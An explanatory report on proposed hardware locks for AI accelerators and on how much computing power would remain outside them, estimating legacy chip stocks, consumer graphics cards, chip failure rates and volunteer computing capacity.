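# Computing power outside hardware locks on advanced AI chips

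## What a hardware lock covers and what it leaves out

A hardware lock is a mechanism in or attached to an AI chip that stops or limits the chip's work unless set conditions hold, for example that the owner has a valid licence. Such locks are still mostly proposals. Researchers have suggested them as a way for states to make credible promises about AI to one another. The most capable AI systems are built with very large numbers of specialised chips, a few companies make nearly all of these chips, and chips cannot be copied the way data or algorithms can. A leading state could therefore lock its chips to show that it was not racing ahead in secret, and could even give a rival part of the key.

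Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that major states hesitate to restrain their own AI industries without credible assurance that competitors are doing the same. A lock could supply that assurance, but only for the chips that have one. If the leading state also keeps data centers full of older, unlocked chips, or could use enough gaming cards for the same work, its rival gains little. Locks reassure the rival only to the extent that the remaining unlocked hardware is too weak to matter.

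The locked fleet is all chips that carry a working lock under a given agreement. Residual compute is all computing capacity usable for AI that no working lock governs. Judging whether residual compute is too weak to matter requires quantities, measured in defined units.

### Chips, training and a unit of account

An AI accelerator is a chip for the arithmetic of neural networks. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs. A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, a list of numbers that can run to hundreds of billions. Training produces the weights by starting from random values and using a dataset to adjust them repeatedly until the network does better at some task. Inference is running the finished model, which uses the weights to turn a user's input into an output. The same accelerators can do both.

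The usual measure of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation (strictly, a floating-point operation, on numbers that can have a fractional part). A chip's speed is its number of FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. The speed depends on how many binary digits the chip spends on each number, since coarser numbers are quicker to multiply. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022 that has become the field's yardstick, peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and at about twice that with 8-bit ones. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and 40% of the peak is a reasonable assumption for a well-run training job. One H100 that works at this rate for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, performs

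10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ s ≈ 3 × 10²¹ FLOP.

This figure converts legal thresholds into numbers of chips. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 mechanisms for overseeing AI chips. About 3,200 H100s could do that much work in 90 days. A 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, told developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Training at that threshold would take about 32,000 H100s over the same period. Frontier developers typically use more than 100,000 H100s, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. A cluster of 100,000 can do about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days.

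Analysts often convert different chips into H100-equivalents (H100e), usually by peak 8-bit operations per second. A chip with twice the H100's peak counts as 2 H100e, and ten chips with a tenth of its peak together count as 1 H100e. The unit makes it easy to add up different kinds of hardware, but it overstates what weak chips can do because it ignores two things that determine whether a chip can do useful work.

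A count of H100 equivalents (H100e) leaves out memory and the links between chips. Chips need fast access to a model's weights, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory. A model of 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 200 gigabytes, so it needs three H100s just to hold the weights. Links matter because thousands of accelerators training one model have to exchange results constantly, and O'Gara and colleagues treat fast connections as a key requirement for training at the frontier. Some proposals would restrict the links instead of the arithmetic. One, which Ansari traces to a US government request for comment, would hold traffic below 1 gigabyte per second outside an authorised group of chips. A thousand H100e in scattered gaming cards is therefore a good deal less useful than a thousand H100s in one building, though how much less depends on the job.

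### How the locks would work

The simplest design is an operating licence that runs out. O'Gara and colleagues divide this design into a licence, a meter and a throttle. The licence is a digital file that allows one chip to do a set amount of work. The issuer signs the file with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature against a matching public key in memory that the chip's owner cannot rewrite. The file includes the chip's identity number, so it works only on that chip, and a serial number, so the chip can reject a licence it has already used. The meter counts down the allowance, which could be set in hours, energy, data transfers or arithmetic operations. James Petrie, whose 2024 design O'Gara and colleagues draw on, prefers ticks of the chip's internal clock, because they are easy to track and roughly follow the amount of training arithmetic. When the allowance reaches zero, the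 throttle slows or stops the chip until a new licence arrives.

Under this arrangement, the issuer disables a chip by declining to renew its authorization, without having to send a stop command. Petrie and colleagues regard this as the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, because a chip's owner controls which signals reach it.

Lock designs differ in how much an unlicensed chip can still do. Ansari describes a design from the research organisation RAND that cuts an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance. At that level, 100,000 H100s would still do the work of 1,000, or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days if the throttle doesn't slow the links between them. This would add to whatever residual compute exists outside the locked fleet. Petrie's design instead halts the chip's essential logic. It spreads thousands of small licence-checking circuits across the chip, and 10,000 of them would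 take up less than 1% of an H100.

A licence meter measures how much work a chip has done but gives little information about what the work was. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a design that aims to cover both. It puts the accelerator, its memory and a second chip, the guarantee processor, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The guarantee processor sits between the accelerator and the outside world, where it can inspect incoming and outgoing data and instructions, and encrypt and sign what leaves.

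For example, a rule might cap the FLOP used to train any model. Each guarantee processor tallies the computation behind every intermediate result and sends the result on with a signed receipt, and the next device adds its own share. Anyone who follows the receipts back to the random starting weights can add up the total for the whole run, across thousands of chips. The system can then certify that "this model took less than X FLOP" without revealing the exact number or the method. If enforcement has been switched on, by the owner or under a treaty, the guarantee processor also blocks any operation that would take the total over the limit. The total leaves out computation done on chips that don't keep a tally.

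FlexHEG rules are software, and Petrie and colleagues leave open who may change them. The options range from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states. They suggest requiring every device to install an update at regular intervals, for example every three months. If a device missed an update, the guarantee processor would stop the accelerator.

Both designs can take keys from more than one party, which would let a state use a domestic control to back a promise to a rival. Petrie and colleagues propose licences that need signatures from all, or a majority, of a set of governments. The chip would hold each government's public key and would run only if the licence came with enough valid signatures. Suppose the leading state's chips needed signatures from both that state and one foreign rival. If the leading state began a forbidden training run, the rival could refuse to sign the next licence,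 and the chips would stop running when the current one expired.

The length of the licence therefore determines how much computing a state could still do after breaking an agreement. With a three-month licence that put no other limit on the work, a state with 100,000 H100s that broke the agreement the day after renewal could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP before the licence expired. A one-week licence would cut that to about 2 × 10²⁵, but it would also give the rival 52 chances a year to interrupt the fleet.

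The main reason to doubt that a leading state would accept a foreign key is that the rival could withhold its signature over a trade dispute, or fail to provide it because the rival's government had stopped functioning. Ansari considers the technical objections to remote disablement less serious than the political one, that it concentrates geopolitical leverage in whoever holds the switch. Petrie and colleagues offer a partial answer, a "baseline ruleset" of permitted work, such as small clusters or approved models, to which chips would revert if no licence came. The more work the ruleset permits, the better it protects the owner and the weaker the lock becomes.

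A state will not trust a guarantee processor that its rival designed. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest putting two in each device, one from each bloc, and having the device shut down if their outputs differ. Even then, a state that can make its own chips can go back to making them without locks. Whether an owner could defeat a lock on an existing chip depends on tamper resistance, which is a separate subject from how much hardware never had a lock.

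### What exists in late 2026

Many of the parts of a hardware lock are already on sale. According to Ansari, the H100 has secret keys that Nvidia fuses into it at the factory, a start-up process that accepts only correctly signed software, a way to prove its configuration to an outside party, and counters that track its operations and data transfers. Intel sells licences, through Intel On Demand, that unlock features of chips customers already own. This is close to an operating licence, though Intel built it to collect money from customers rather than to restrain a government.

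Ansari sorts mechanisms into four grades of readiness. Two of the complete locks, flexHEG and hardware off-switches, are graded "requires R&D", meaning that they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Control by several parties' keys gets the lowest grade, "speculative". It has no prototype either, and Ansari lists basic questions that remain open, including how to manage the keys and what should happen when a signatory does not respond. Petrie and colleagues are more hopeful about flexHEG. They are confident that some version is feasible, but concede that early versions may have to compromise on security and on how elaborate the rules can be.

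Even a finished design would take years to have much effect. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that manufacturers would need 1 to 4 years to build the mechanism into all leading accelerators. The previous generation of chips would then remain useful at the frontier for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work. The estimate for older chips assumes that the total stock keeps growing at its recent pace, so that they become a small share of it. If growth slows, they would matter for longer. Add-on parts or changes to firmware (the low-level software that runs a chip) could come sooner, but would require more work on each machine or provide weaker security.

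On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, the newer companies that rent out AI chips, must run its Fleet Intelligence software to counter smuggling (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The system covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and uses server data and signal delays to judge whether they are where they should be (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). It monitors the chips but does not lock them. Nvidia has opposed anything stronger, saying in a statement that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (quoted in Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025).

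The Chip Security Act, now before the US Congress, would likewise make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips that go abroad. On 4 December, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, but it is not yet law. The requirement is modest, since the March 2026 text counts periodic on-site audits as a "chip security mechanism" and gives the department up to a year to impose it (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

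Even so, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing from them in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account. In any case, the bill would not reassure a rival state that feared American AI, because it covers chips that leave the United States and the rival would want locks on those that stay.

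### The sum of what is left

Suppose that the locks work and that a leading state puts them on every new accelerator it makes. Residual compute is then the sum of five quantities:

residual compute = legacy chips + consumer devices + other processors + new chips below the definition + undeclared chips.

- Legacy chips are AI accelerators that left the factory before the agreement required locks. They stay in this term until someone retrofits, retires or destroys them.
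- Consumer devices are gaming graphics cards, personal computers and phones. Aarne and Petrie expect that an agreement could simply exempt them, given some effort to stop any one buyer from stockpiling them.
- Other processors are mainly the general-purpose chips that run ordinary servers, which can do neural-network arithmetic slowly.
- New chips below the definition are those that fall short of whatever performance line the agreement draws, or are too specialised for its wording.
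- Undeclared chips are those missing from the official count, because somebody smuggled them, made them in secret or left them off a register. One estimate that Tavenner (2026) cites in *Should We Track AI Chips?* has more than 450,000 advanced chips reaching China by smuggling in 2024 and 2025 alone.

Aarne and Petrie discuss nearly all of these but do not add them up. In a total, an old accelerator in a secret data centre should count once, as undeclared, even though it is also a legacy chip, because an inspector can do nothing about it until someone finds it. The total in H100e is also an upper limit, since reaching it would require one owner to gather all the chips, fit the model into their memory, link them well enough to work together and run each at its peak.

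Aarne and Petrie accept that some computing power will always remain outside the locks, and they think the world could tolerate this. They argue that whoever has the most computing power will keep the most capable models and can use them to defend against what everyone else builds with unlocked chips, so an agreement needs to govern only the frontier as it advances. This argument is fairly persuasive about terrorists or small companies. It is much weaker for a leading state and its rival, because the leading state may own the unlocked chips and the rival can't count on having more computing power. For that case, Aarne and Petrie propose a census of unlocked chips, followed by registration and inspections. But the rival needs to know how much unlocked computing power the locking state could bring under its own control, and a worldwide total doesn't provide that number.

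## AI chips made before the locks

Every AI accelerator that exists when a lock requirement takes effect is a legacy chip. No government or company publishes a count of these chips. The most complete estimate comes from *AI Chip Sales*, a database in which the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI infers sales from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports.

To estimate how many chips Nvidia, the largest seller, has sold, Epoch AI splits the company's quarterly revenue from AI computing hardware among the chip models on sale and divides each part by an estimated price. The results are fairly close to Nvidia's own figures. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding sales to China. Epoch AI's estimates are 4.3 million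 and 2.5 million. Its estimates for Amazon's Trainium chips are based on weaker evidence. The database also omits several smaller makers, which probably account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

### The stock in 2026

Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of these were operating by then if a chip takes one quarter to go from sale to service, or about 12 million if it takes two. An agreement on locks should use the 20 million figure, because chips that aren't running yet also lack locks. Even that figure is slightly low, since it leaves out chips that Nvidia and others had made but not sold, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes.

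Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page of the institute's latest findings, reports that computing capacity rose 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Sales up to mid-2025 came to about 12 million H100e, so the stock a year later was about 31 million. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped another 2 million H100e of them between July and September 2026. If the stock kept growing at the same rate, it would reach about 52 million H100e by the end of 2026.

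Growth has slowed. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022 to late 2025. The capacity that manufacturers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when the H100 was new and ChatGPT had just set off a rush to buy it. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

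These figures are accurate enough for calculating shares and growth rates, but much less useful as an inventory. Most of Epoch AI's ranges for a particular chip run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. Errors partly cancel when many estimates are added together, but a 10% error in a stock of 31 million H100e would still be about 3 million, more than any single AI developer was using at the end of 2025.

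Most of these "legacy" chips are recent. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 18 million H100e by autumn 2025. Blackwell chips, on sale only since late 2024, supplied a little over a third of that, and Hopper chips about a quarter. Google's TPUs made up 17%, Amazon's chips 10%, AMD's 6% and Huawei's 4%. Nvidia's A100, the leading chip until the H100 replaced it, supplied 2%. Nvidia had sold about a million A100s and close variants since the start of 2022, but each counts as about 0.3 H100e.

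Chips sold in 2025 made up 62% of the total. Blackwell's share has also kept rising, and its two main versions supplied roughly 40% of the world's capacity by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming*. If a lock requirement had started then, the unlocked chips would have included the best on the market.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

A rival state cares most about the chips that the leading state could take control of, and a few companies own most of the stock. Epoch AI estimates that five American operators of very large data centers, or hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Their share was about 14 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents. Google alone had around 5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*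 (2026), while all Chinese companies together had just over 5% of the total, not counting smuggled chips.

AI chips are not always in the same country as the companies that own or use them, since American companies build data centers abroad and Chinese companies rent capacity there. Epoch AI reports that customs records suggest 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. Whether measured by ownership or location, the American stock is at least seven times the Chinese one. A rule that locked only new chips would preserve this lead in unlocked chips, and a US government that wanted to use it would have to deal with only a handful of firms. China therefore has good reason to ask for more than locks on new chips.

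The companies that train the most advanced models use a smaller part of the stock than one might expect. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of 2025, each with a 90% interval:

| Developer | Capacity in use (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
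| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The central estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100e, which is 38% of the operating stock if chips take one quarter to install and about half if they take two. The rest of the world's accelerators are used to run smaller companies' models, select advertisements and social media posts to show users, generate images, or do scientific work. Epoch AI expects the leading developers' share to grow quickly, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding capacity faster than the industry as a whole.

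Under an agreement on locks, the chips used outside frontier AI would be a reserve that could be moved to a large training run without making any new chips. Their owners would lose money, because recommending advertisements is very profitable. A rival that looked only at the leading developers' data centers would therefore miss at least half of what the leading state could use.

### How fast the unlocked share falls

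Suppose that from some date every new accelerator in the world carries a working lock. Let S be the stock of unlocked chips on that date, in H100e. Let g be the factor by which the world's total stock grows each year, and f the fraction of the old chips that fail each year. After t years the old chips still working amount to S(1 − f)ᵗ, and the total is S × gᵗ. Dividing one by the other gives

legacy share = ((1 − f) / g)ᵗ.

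The starting stock S cancels, so the share depends only on growth, failures and time. If the total grows 2.6-fold a year and no chips fail, the legacy share is 1/2.6, or 38%, after one year, 15% after two and 6% after three. A failure rate of 9% a year would lower these figures only to 35%, 12% and 4%, so nearly all of the fall comes from new chips adding to the total.

The share is far more sensitive to growth. The table ignores failures. Its "flat sales" row starts from 20 million H100e in late 2025 and assumes that sales stay at their 2025 level of about 13 million a year.

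| World stock after locks begin | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 3.3-fold a year | 30% | 9% | 3% |
| Grows 2.6-fold a year | 38% | 15% | 6% |
| Doubles each year | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| Flat sales | 60% | 43% | 33% |
| No new chips | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Past sales show that the faster rows are realistic, at least during a boom. In Epoch AI's quarterly figures, chips sold before January 2025 made up 38% of all capacity by autumn 2025, and chips sold before January 2024 made up about 9%. The 9% figure is slightly low because the data for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin only in 2024, but those companies were a small part of the market before then. If governments had required locks from the start of 2024, more than 90% of the world's AI computing capacity would have had one within two years.

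Whether growth will continue at this pace is much less certain. If locks had begun in mid-2026, with 31 million H100e in the world, the legacy share would fall to 6% three years later only if the total reached about 545 million. Epoch AI points out that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output, and that nothing guarantees rapid growth after 2026. The second and third years of the 2.6-fold row are best read as what would happen if the boom continued.

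The formula for the legacy share doesn't show how much a delay would add to the unlocked stock. Every chip sold during the one to four years that Petrie and Aarne allow for building locks into new accelerators would be unlocked. At 2.6-fold annual growth, a requirement that took effect at the end of 2026 would leave about 52 million H100e unlocked, and one that took effect a year later would leave about 135 million. The legacy share would then fall at the same rate in both cases, but the later requirement would leave 83 million more H100e outside the locks.

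### The amount behind the percentage

The legacy share falls from 38% to 6% because the locked fleet grows. Owners of the old chips can still do almost exactly as much computing as on the day the locks began. The smaller share matters if the aim is to keep the locked fleet ahead of everything else, but it does little to reassure a rival that wants to know whether the leading state could train a dangerous model in secret.

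Even a small part of the stock is a lot of computing power. If a recall or retrofit dealt with 95% of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, a million H100e would remain. At about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP per H100 in 90 days, these would perform about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in that time.

Grok 4, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025, had the largest training run on public record, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI. The leftover 5% could do six times as much computation in three months. This probably overstates how far the leftover chips could exceed the largest run, because developers now disclose little about their training and someone has very likely passed Grok 4's total since. The computation used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year. If that trend held, the biggest runs of late 2026 would use around 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and a million H100e would need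 about five months to match one.

A developer needs computing power for experiments as well as final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that experiments took most of the computing that OpenAI devoted to research and development in 2024. A million H100e would be enough for both. OpenAI, which probably had more computing power than any other developer at the end of 2025, split its capacity about evenly that year between research and development and serving its users. That would have left roughly 870,000 H100e for research and development at the end of the year, less than the leftover 5%.

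If the legacy share falls to 5% through growth alone, far more unlocked computing power remains. Had locks begun at the end of 2025 and the total kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the unlocked share would reach 5% after a little over three years, with all 20 million H100e still in service apart from failures. Together they could perform about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 90 days, or 120 times the computation used to train Grok 4. No one could use them all for one job, because they are spread across many sites and owners. But most are in clusters built for AI, so they are more useful for training than the same number of H100e in gaming cards.

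### If chip production stops

An agreement meant to slow AI down might also limit chip manufacturing. If no new chips are made, g is 1 and the legacy share stays at 100% for as long as the existing chips last, so a rule that applies only to new chips would cover no chips. If factories keep running but sales stay flat, a third of the world's capacity is still unlocked after three years.

A halt would immediately stop the stock of unlocked chips from growing. But it would also keep a large fleet of locked chips from being built to outweigh the old ones, and Aarne and Petrie's case for tolerating some unlocked hardware depends on the locked fleet being more powerful. Governments that wanted both a halt and locks would have to retrofit or recall existing chips, because otherwise the unlocked stock would shrink only as chips wore out.

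### How long old chips last

Epoch AI estimated in February 2025 that failures had removed about 7% of the Nvidia computing capacity installed up to then, or as much as 27% on pessimistic assumptions. These losses look small partly because the fleet was young. Nvidia's total capacity had been growing 2.3-fold a year, so the average unit of capacity was only about 1.2 years old. At that growth rate, a steady failure rate of about 6% a year would produce a cumulative loss of 7%, and a rate of about 27% a year would produce a loss of 27%.

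More recent evidence is closer to the lower rate. A Meta study of its Llama model found that 9% of AI processors failed per year, according to a December 2025 report in SpaceDaily. Gil Luria, an analyst at the financial firm D.A. Davidson, says in the same report that AI chips fail more often than processors used to because they run so hot that some burn out. The 9% figure may overstate permanent losses, since technicians can repair some faults. It may also understate failures in older fleets, because few of today's chips are old enough to show wear.

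At any failure rate the evidence supports, waiting for chips to fail would be a slow way to eliminate the computing power outside the locks. If no chips were added to a stock of 31 million H100e, about 19 million would remain after five years at a 9% annual failure rate, and half the stock would take more than seven years to fail. At 27% a year, about 6.4 million would remain after five years, which is still more than three times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

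The supply of spare parts would affect the rate. Fans, power supplies and cables are ordinary goods, but an accelerator is harder to repair because its fast memory is in the same package as the processor. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this memory, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC joins it to the rest of the chip. If production stopped, owners could replace failed accelerators only with unsold stock or ones taken from other machines. An exemption for spare parts would be risky, since a replacement package is in effect a new accelerator.

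Owners usually retire chips for economic reasons, well before they fail. Newer chips do the same work with less electricity and in less space. An A100's rated power is about 1,270 watts per H100e, compared with 700 for an H100 and about 475 for a Blackwell B200. A data center with a fixed electricity supply can therefore do 2.7 times as much computation if its owner replaces A100s with B200s. Older chips are even further behind at running finished models than their H100e figures suggest.

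This is why estimates of "useful life" vary widely. Luria thinks AI chips lose 85% to 90% of their market value within three to four years. Shine's *AI's US$400b problem* reports that sceptics of the AI boom, such as the investor Michael Burry, put the chips' realistic lifespan at two or three years, which Nvidia disputed in an unusual public statement. Epoch AI considers three to six years typical. The dispute is mainly about accounting, because a company that writes its chips off too slowly overstates its profits, but a fully written-off chip still performs as many FLOP as it did when new.

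Another common measure, Epoch AI's frontier lifespan, also depends on the supply of newer chips. It runs from a chip's release to the publication of the last model trained on it that ranked among the ten largest by training computation. The median is 3.9 years, and individual designs range from 2.3 to 4.5 years. Chips fall out of frontier training because developers build larger clusters of newer ones. If newer chips stopped arriving, or arrived with locks that their owners wanted to avoid, old chips could stay in frontier training for much longer.

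Events in 2026 suggest that owners keep older chips when computing power is scarce. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of the year, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which opened in 2024, and part of the newer Colossus 2. A lock requirement could create a similar scarcity of unlocked chips, which would give owners a reason to keep or resell chips they would otherwise have scrapped.

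A state that wanted to keep old chips running could afford the electricity. A million H100s draw 0.7 gigawatts, and cooling and other equipment roughly double that. Running them for 90 days would take about 3 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost around $240 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The chips would have cost $25 billion at $25,000 each.

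## Consumer graphics cards, personal computers and phones

A gaming graphics card does the same kind of arithmetic as an AI accelerator. Drawing a scene and running a neural network both take huge numbers of multiplications that a chip can do in parallel, and Nvidia builds its gaming and data-centre chips from closely related designs. Yet proposals for international rules on AI rarely cover gaming cards. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify compliance with such rules, excludes consumer GPUs and leaves it to further research whether anyone could use them to break an agreement.

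### How many cards there are

The market-research firm Jon Peddie Research estimates that manufacturers shipped 44.8 million graphics cards for desktop computers in 2025 and 11.2 million from July to September 2026 (Peddie, 2026, *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*). Adding the earlier 2026 counts in Peddie's *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* and PC Gamer's *The latest market data shows GPU shipments are holding up for now* (2026) brings the total for the first nine months of 2026 to 35.5 million.

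About 35 million graphics cards shipped in 2024. This total adds the quarterly counts reprinted by TechPowerUp and by GFreeman, in *Q3'24 PC Graphics AiB Shipments Decreased 14.5% Compared to the Last Quarter*, to a fourth-quarter figure worked back from the 36% annual rise that Andreadis reports in *NVIDIA and GeForce RTX has 94% of the discrete GPU market*.

Manufacturers therefore shipped about 115 million cards between January 2024 and September 2026. If shipments in 2022 and 2023 matched those of 2024, those years add about 70 million, for a total of about 185 million fairly recent cards. Jon Peddie Research forecasts a similar number, 193 million cards in use by 2030, but in late 2024 it expected only 119 million by 2028. PC Gamer warns that the number of cards shipped may differ from the number sold.

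Nvidia's revenue offers only a rough check, because the company no longer publishes a gaming figure. Its August 2026 results did not mention GeForce, its gaming brand (Andreadis, 2026, *NVIDIA's Q2 2027 financial report doesn't mention GeForce RTX or Gaming*). For the following quarter, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centers. The other $8.2 billion came from gaming, workstations, cars and everything else. Nvidia makes the chips for about 94% of graphics cards, or roughly 10.5 million a quarter, so its revenue per card averages at most about $780. The RTX 5090, its top gaming card, launched at $2,000, so it must be a small part of sales.

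### The total in H100 equivalents

Nvidia's published specifications give the following figures for a cheap card and the top card in each recent generation:

| Generation | Cheap card | H100e | Memory | Top card | H100e | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2020 | RTX 3060 | 0.05 | 12 GB | RTX 3090 | 0.14 | 24 GB |
| From 2022 | RTX 4060 | 0.06 | 8 GB | RTX 4090 | 0.33 | 24 GB |
| From 2025 | RTX 5060 | 0.08 | 8 GB | RTX 5090 | 0.42 | 32 GB |

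The top cards have improved much faster than the cheap ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) counts 100 high-end gaming cards as equal to 33 H100s, the same ratio the table uses for the RTX 4090.

Cheaper models sell in the largest numbers. An average of 0.1 H100e seems reasonable for cards sold since 2024, and 0.07 for those sold in the two years before, which gives

115 million × 0.1 + 70 million × 0.07 ≈ 16 million H100e.

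The averages are assumptions, since no public source breaks down sales by model. Plausible averages run from about 40% lower to 50% higher, which gives a range of 10 to 24 million H100e. These counts leave out gaming laptops, which might add a quarter. Including them raises the central estimate to about 20 million H100e, with a range of 12 to 30 million.

On paper, gamers own about as much computing power as all the AI accelerators sold by the end of 2025 provide, but their share is falling. The graphics cards shipped in 2025 added about 4.5 million H100e, while the AI accelerators sold that year added about 13 million.

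Including weaker devices could make the total on paper almost arbitrarily large. Peddie, in *Q1'26 PC GPU shipments decreased by -7.5% from last quarter*, counts 70.3 million graphics processors of all kinds shipped in PCs in early 2026, most of them built into the main processor. He expects 3 billion to be in use by 2029, which would add 15 million H100e at 0.005 each. A billion recent phones at 0.01 each would add 10 million, though a phone running at full load would soon overheat and slow down. A hundred million game consoles would add only about 1 million, and consoles run only software that their makers approve.

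Apple has sold laptops with 128 GB of unified memory, which the main and graphics processors share, and a desktop with 512 GB. These computers can hold models too large for any single gaming card. But they do arithmetic at only a few hundredths of an H100's speed, so they are much better suited to running a model for one person than to training one.

### Why most of it is hard to use

Gaming cards have plenty of memory in total, but it is split into small amounts across many cards. An RTX 5090 has 76 GB per H100e, close to the H100's own 80 GB. A 200 GB model of 100 billion weights fits in 3 H100s but needs 7 RTX 5090s or 25 RTX 5060s. Training by the usual method takes about 16 bytes per weight, because the chips also store the latest corrections to each weight and running averages of past ones. Training the same model therefore needs at least 20 H100s, 50 RTX 5090s or 200 RTX 5060s.

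Splitting a model across more cards means more traffic between them, and gaming cards exchange data slowly. H100s in the same server can exchange data at about 450 GB per second in each direction. Nvidia dropped its fast direct link from gaming cards after the 2020 generation, so newer cards have to communicate through the computer's expansion slots, at 64 GB per second at best. Home internet connections are thousands of times slower still. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts typical home upload speed at about 60 megabits per second. Sending the 200 GB model once would take less than half a second between H100s, about three seconds between gaming cards in one computer, and more than seven hours from a house. Low-communication training, in which machines exchange updates rarely or in compressed form, reduces this traffic but does not eliminate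 it.

Gaming cards also use more electricity for the same work. An RTX 5090 draws up to 575 watts. That is about 1,370 watts per H100e, compared with about 1,900 for an RTX 5060 and 700 for an H100. In homes the load and the heat are spread over millions of rooms, but in a server rack the cards' thick coolers take up space and blow hot air onto neighbouring cards. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 4090 cards reportedly hoarded for sale to China* describes Chinese workshops that dismantle gaming cards and rebuild them for AI servers, with coolers that push the heat out of the case and, for the RTX 3080, twice the original memory.

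Nvidia's driver licence prohibits using its consumer cards in data centers. This deters companies that depend on Nvidia for support and warranties, but it would be unlikely to deter a government preparing to break a treaty in secret.

*Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a 2024 paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), examined most of these obstacles and concluded that a substantial engineering effort could manage them. It estimated that data-centre GPUs would be about three times as fast as consumer ones at training large models in 2025, and about five times by 2035. A million gaming cards in purpose-built facilities might therefore do the work of 330,000 data-centre chips. Cards left in people's homes would do much less, and their owners would have to agree to share them.

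### What people have actually lent

Volunteer computing projects, in which people let researchers use their idle computers, give some idea of how many owners would agree. The largest was Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move. *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues, 2021) reports that more than 700,000 volunteers supplied it with 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in April 2020, when it turned to COVID-19. Epoch AI calculates that a network this fast could do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, similar to the amount used to train GPT-4 or other models of its generation.

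That was an unusual moment, when the cause was popular and much of the world was at home. The number of machines in a network is also a poor guide to its computing power. BOINC, a network that serves many scientific projects, had over 790,000 active computers a few weeks earlier but supplied only 4.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, less than a fiftieth as much.

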